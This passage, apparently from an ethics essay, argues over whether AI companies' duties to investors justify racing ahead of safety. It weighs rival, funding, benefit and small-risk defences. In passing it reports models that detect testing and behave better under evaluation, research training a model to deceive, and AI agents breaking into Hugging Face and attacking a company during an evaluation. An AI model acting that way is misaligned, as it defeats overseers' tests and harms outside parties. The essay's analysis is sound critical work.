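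Even if the defence justifies taking part, it may not justify going as fast as possible. Amodei concedes that a company can influence its rivals without being ahead of them, although he thinks it has less influence that way. Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic includes the remark "you can't do safety from second place", which suggests a less patient view inside the company. A company that relies on the defence should also be unwilling to become like the rival it fears. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether American companies will loosen their models' guardrails as Chinese models that answer almost anything become more competitive. A careful company that did this might keep its customers, but it would give up some of the care that was supposed to make its victory worth having.

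The defence also gets weaker if the rivals are willing to slow down, as several said they were in September. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, makes the game-theoretic point that a coordinated effort will fail if one party doesn't comply, and Zuckerberg had declined to take part. He had argued in August that delaying the release of American models by even a month could seriously endanger the country's lead.

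But slowing down can still be worthwhile when one company refuses to. How much that company can gain depends on how far behind it starts. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a six-week delay might let another American company catch up but would not normally put a Chinese company ahead, though a two-year delay might. An executive who says that a worse rival would win should therefore say which rival, and how long the delay would have to be.

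### Slowing would cost the money for safety work

Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and safety researchers can't study those models until someone builds them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described this in 2023 as one of Anthropic's founding beliefs. Anthropic's researchers were trying to train a model to deceive people to find out which methods would stop it. Very capable models now cost billions of dollars, and investors won't supply the money unless they expect to get it back. In July 2025, WIRED obtained a memo in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told his staff that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without money from the Gulf states. A company that falls behind may therefore lose both the money for its safety research and the models it needs to study.

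The argument doesn't assume that investors' interests outweigh anyone's safety. A courageous owner with no savings could make the same argument to her bank.

How good this defence is depends on what the company does with the money. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That week may not be typical, and the figure may understate the company's effort, because some safety work needs skilled people more than computing power. Amodei says that Anthropic has since moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than a hundred others. Still, it is hard to defend all of the spending by pointing to the safety research if most of the money goes to making the models more capable.

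The company would also have to be short of money. Anthropic had plenty of cash even before it sold shares to the public, so it could clearly afford a delay of a few weeks.

The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors either. On the day Amodei announced it, the company's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches reasonably says that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. At most, the rise is evidence that a short delay won't necessarily drive investors away, and we can't infer anything from it about a long one.

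Another danger of raising money for safety is that the money may change the company. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes Jasmine Sun's view that Anthropic will use the proceeds of its share sale to reach self-improving AI before its rivals. It also quotes Parmy Olson, who recalls that after Facebook went public in 2012, Zuckerberg kept talking about connecting people while he introduced harmful ways of keeping them on the site. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's claim that safety and profit support each other because businesses want models they can control and understand. If he is right, the company doesn't need to race to pay for safety; otherwise, it will have to disappoint its investors or do less of the safety work it raised the money for.

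### The benefits are large for everyone

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. Suppose AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year. If a company delays this by six weeks, about 1.2 million people will die who could have lived. They would have as much reason to complain about excessive caution as others have to complain about recklessness.

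I think this is the most attractive of the four defences, because it doesn't treat the people at risk as mere obstacles. An AI company can tell almost everyone that it is exposing them to danger for the sake of a benefit they will share, as we do when we let each other drive.

But a company that slows down only delays the cures, so we should compare the benefits of having them six weeks earlier with the risk of rushing to get them. If the delay would lead to 1.2 million deaths, it is still justified when it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 7,000. (This ignores people who would have been born later, and counting them would make the delay look better.) A year's delay would lead to 10 million deaths and would have to reduce the chance by more than 1 in 800. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something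 going seriously wrong. If that risk is anything like 25%, or even 5%, a great reduction would be many times larger than 1 in 800.

The calculation would give a different result for someone who thought the extra time would be wasted. Amodei says he used to think so, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. An executive could therefore accept the calculation and still oppose slowing down at a particular time.

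Even if the expected benefits of racing outweigh the risks, some people will object that the executive has no right to make that judgment for them. A woman of 80 with cancer might accept a small chance of disaster in return for a cure next year, while a healthy student might prefer to wait. The company can't develop AI at a different speed for each of them. When nobody can opt out of a shared risk, we usually want a public body to decide whether to take it, and we want that body to know what the company knows. This objection is about who decides rather than how large the benefits are, so it would apply equally to a rich owner who planned to give the cures away.

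### The risk is small

An executive could also say that the danger is much smaller than people think. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that safety is an engineering problem, and that people can control AI because they build it. We have learned to make aeroplanes safe without forbidding anyone to build faster ones. No one was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and companies have strong reasons to fix a product that attacks their business partners.

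If the risk really is small enough, nobody needs a special justification for imposing it. For example, anyone who boils a kettle in a block of flats imposes a tiny risk on strangers.

It is hard to know that the risk is small. Anthropic says in its prospectus that models may detect when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model may behave better during a test than in use, a problem engineers don't face when they test a bridge. People can also create things they can't control, such as fires. Recent tests aren't reassuring. According to Punto Informatico, one of Meta's models attacked a real company during an evaluation in August 2026.

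Zuckerberg's point about liability is a good one for ordinary accidents, but not for the largest disasters. If a faulty agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can sue, and the company will be more careful next time. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a disaster does $20 trillion of damage and the company that caused it is worth $2 trillion, its shareholders lose at most a tenth of what others lose. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives them far too little reason to prevent such a disaster, and if it killed everyone, no one would be left to sue.

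The definition of racing also makes this defence hard to use. Racing means going faster than one's own view of safety would favour, so an executive who thinks that his company's pace is safe is not racing. Zuckerberg seems to think that Meta's pace is safe, so the question for him is whether that belief is reasonable. Amodei's claim that the risks can be very small assumes that developers make the right choices, and he now thinks that one of those choices is to slow down. Someone who admits to racing therefore can't easily add that the risk is small, unless he means that it is small even at a pace he thinks is too fast.

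Executives often combine these defences, and reasonably so. A small risk may be acceptable in return for a large benefit, even if neither point would be enough alone. But if all four defences together don't quite justify racing, the duty to investors can't make up the difference.

### Founders who answer to nobody

The argument from investors' returns presents the executive as someone who does what other people have asked. That hardly describes Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders, who control most of the votes at their companies. They still have duties to their investors, but the investors can neither order them to race nor dismiss them for slowing down.

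These founders are much closer to the woman who owns her whole company. They can choose the pace much as she can, so they don't need to imagine what a sole owner could permissibly do. They also lack the excuse of a manager who is afraid of losing her job. Nadella, whose shareholders could replace him, might have a little of that excuse, although few people would think that losing a very well-paid job excused much.

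Anthropic's founders have also promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, so they have less to gain from racing than they otherwise would. The promise is to their credit and may make their other reasons easier to believe, but it doesn't permit them to endanger others. If I may not endanger my neighbours to make $1 million, I still may not do it when I plan to give $800,000 of it to a hospital.

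### Investors who are also at risk

Unlike shareholders in a furniture company, who may live far from the fumes, shareholders in an AI company can't move away from the harm it might cause. Anthropic warns its shareholders in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they are among the people at risk.

Perhaps an investor who reads the prospectus and buys the shares accepts the danger for herself. But she can't accept it for her children, let alone for people who have never heard of the company. Many shareholders haven't accepted it even for themselves, because they own the shares through a pension fund and have never seen the prospectus.

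Racing may not be in investors' interest either. Suppose a teacher has $10,000 of shares, and racing would increase their value by 20%. She gains $2,000. If racing also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will be killed, she is in effect being paid $2 million per life to take that risk. American regulators usually assume that people want more than $10 million per life, which here would be more than $10,000. She would be right to refuse the deal for her own sake, without considering the risk to anyone else. Someone with $10 million of shares would gain $2 million for the same risk, and might accept.

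So a manager who cares about his investors as people, and not just about the value of their shares, may have to slow down for their sake. It would be peculiar to call him loyal to them if he thought that he owed them only money and that their lives were somebody else's business.

### One company's share of the risk

An executive might reply that his company gets the blame in these calculations for what the whole industry does. If his company slowed down, others would continue, and the danger might hardly change.

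We can allow for this by counting only the difference his company makes. Suppose the total chance that everyone dies is 5%, and by slowing down he would reduce it by a hundredth of that, or 0.05 percentage points. That amounts to 4 million deaths on average. If he thinks the true figure is equally likely to be a hundredth, a thousandth or nothing, the average is still almost 1.5 million deaths.

If he says that his contribution to the danger is tiny because someone else would have built the model anyway, he can't also take credit for everything the model does. If a rival would build an equally good model a month later, his company brings the cures forward by only a month.

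Slowing down could also increase the danger, if a careful company leaves more of the market to a careless one. This is the defence about the worse rival again, and an executive who believes it should be able to explain why his company's pace would have that effect. If he can't, his uncertainty is a reason to find out more, and perhaps to let evaluators in, but not to go faster.

The case is harder when several companies are each about to do something that would be disastrous on its own. If one holds back, the disaster happens anyway, so no single company's choice makes a difference. Philosophers disagree about why taking part is wrong, but hardly anyone thinks that five people who poison the same well are innocent because four would have been enough. Acting for shareholders would not excuse the fifth person either.

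### What an executive can still tell investors

Executives still have duties to investors. Suppose the head of an AI company delays a model by six weeks because it failed its safety tests, and the delay costs $2 billion. She shouldn't hide that cost from the shareholders, and she can explain what went wrong in the tests and what would have to change before she released the model. If the model then passes and she has no other reason to wait, she owes it to them to release it promptly.

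A manager can also explain ordinary business decisions in terms of their returns. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video models, although they would have been commercially attractive, because it wanted the computing power for research and safety. Shareholders may reasonably ask whether that was a good use of their money, just as they may ask about salaries and computer chips. Because the money is theirs, a manager is wrong to answer that her mission is too important for such questions.

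If she thinks that one of the four defences justifies moving quickly, she can say so, and add that her investors will profit from it. But she should defend her decision with reasons she could also give to people who own no shares. She can tell investors before they buy that she will sometimes slow down at their expense, and ask them to support laws that would slow her rivals too. Amodei has proposed that every leading company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This rule would cost each company's investors less than if their company alone waited that long.

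Some investors may still want the manager to race. They can sell their shares or, where they have the votes, replace her. Investors at Anthropic and Meta don't have enough votes to do that.
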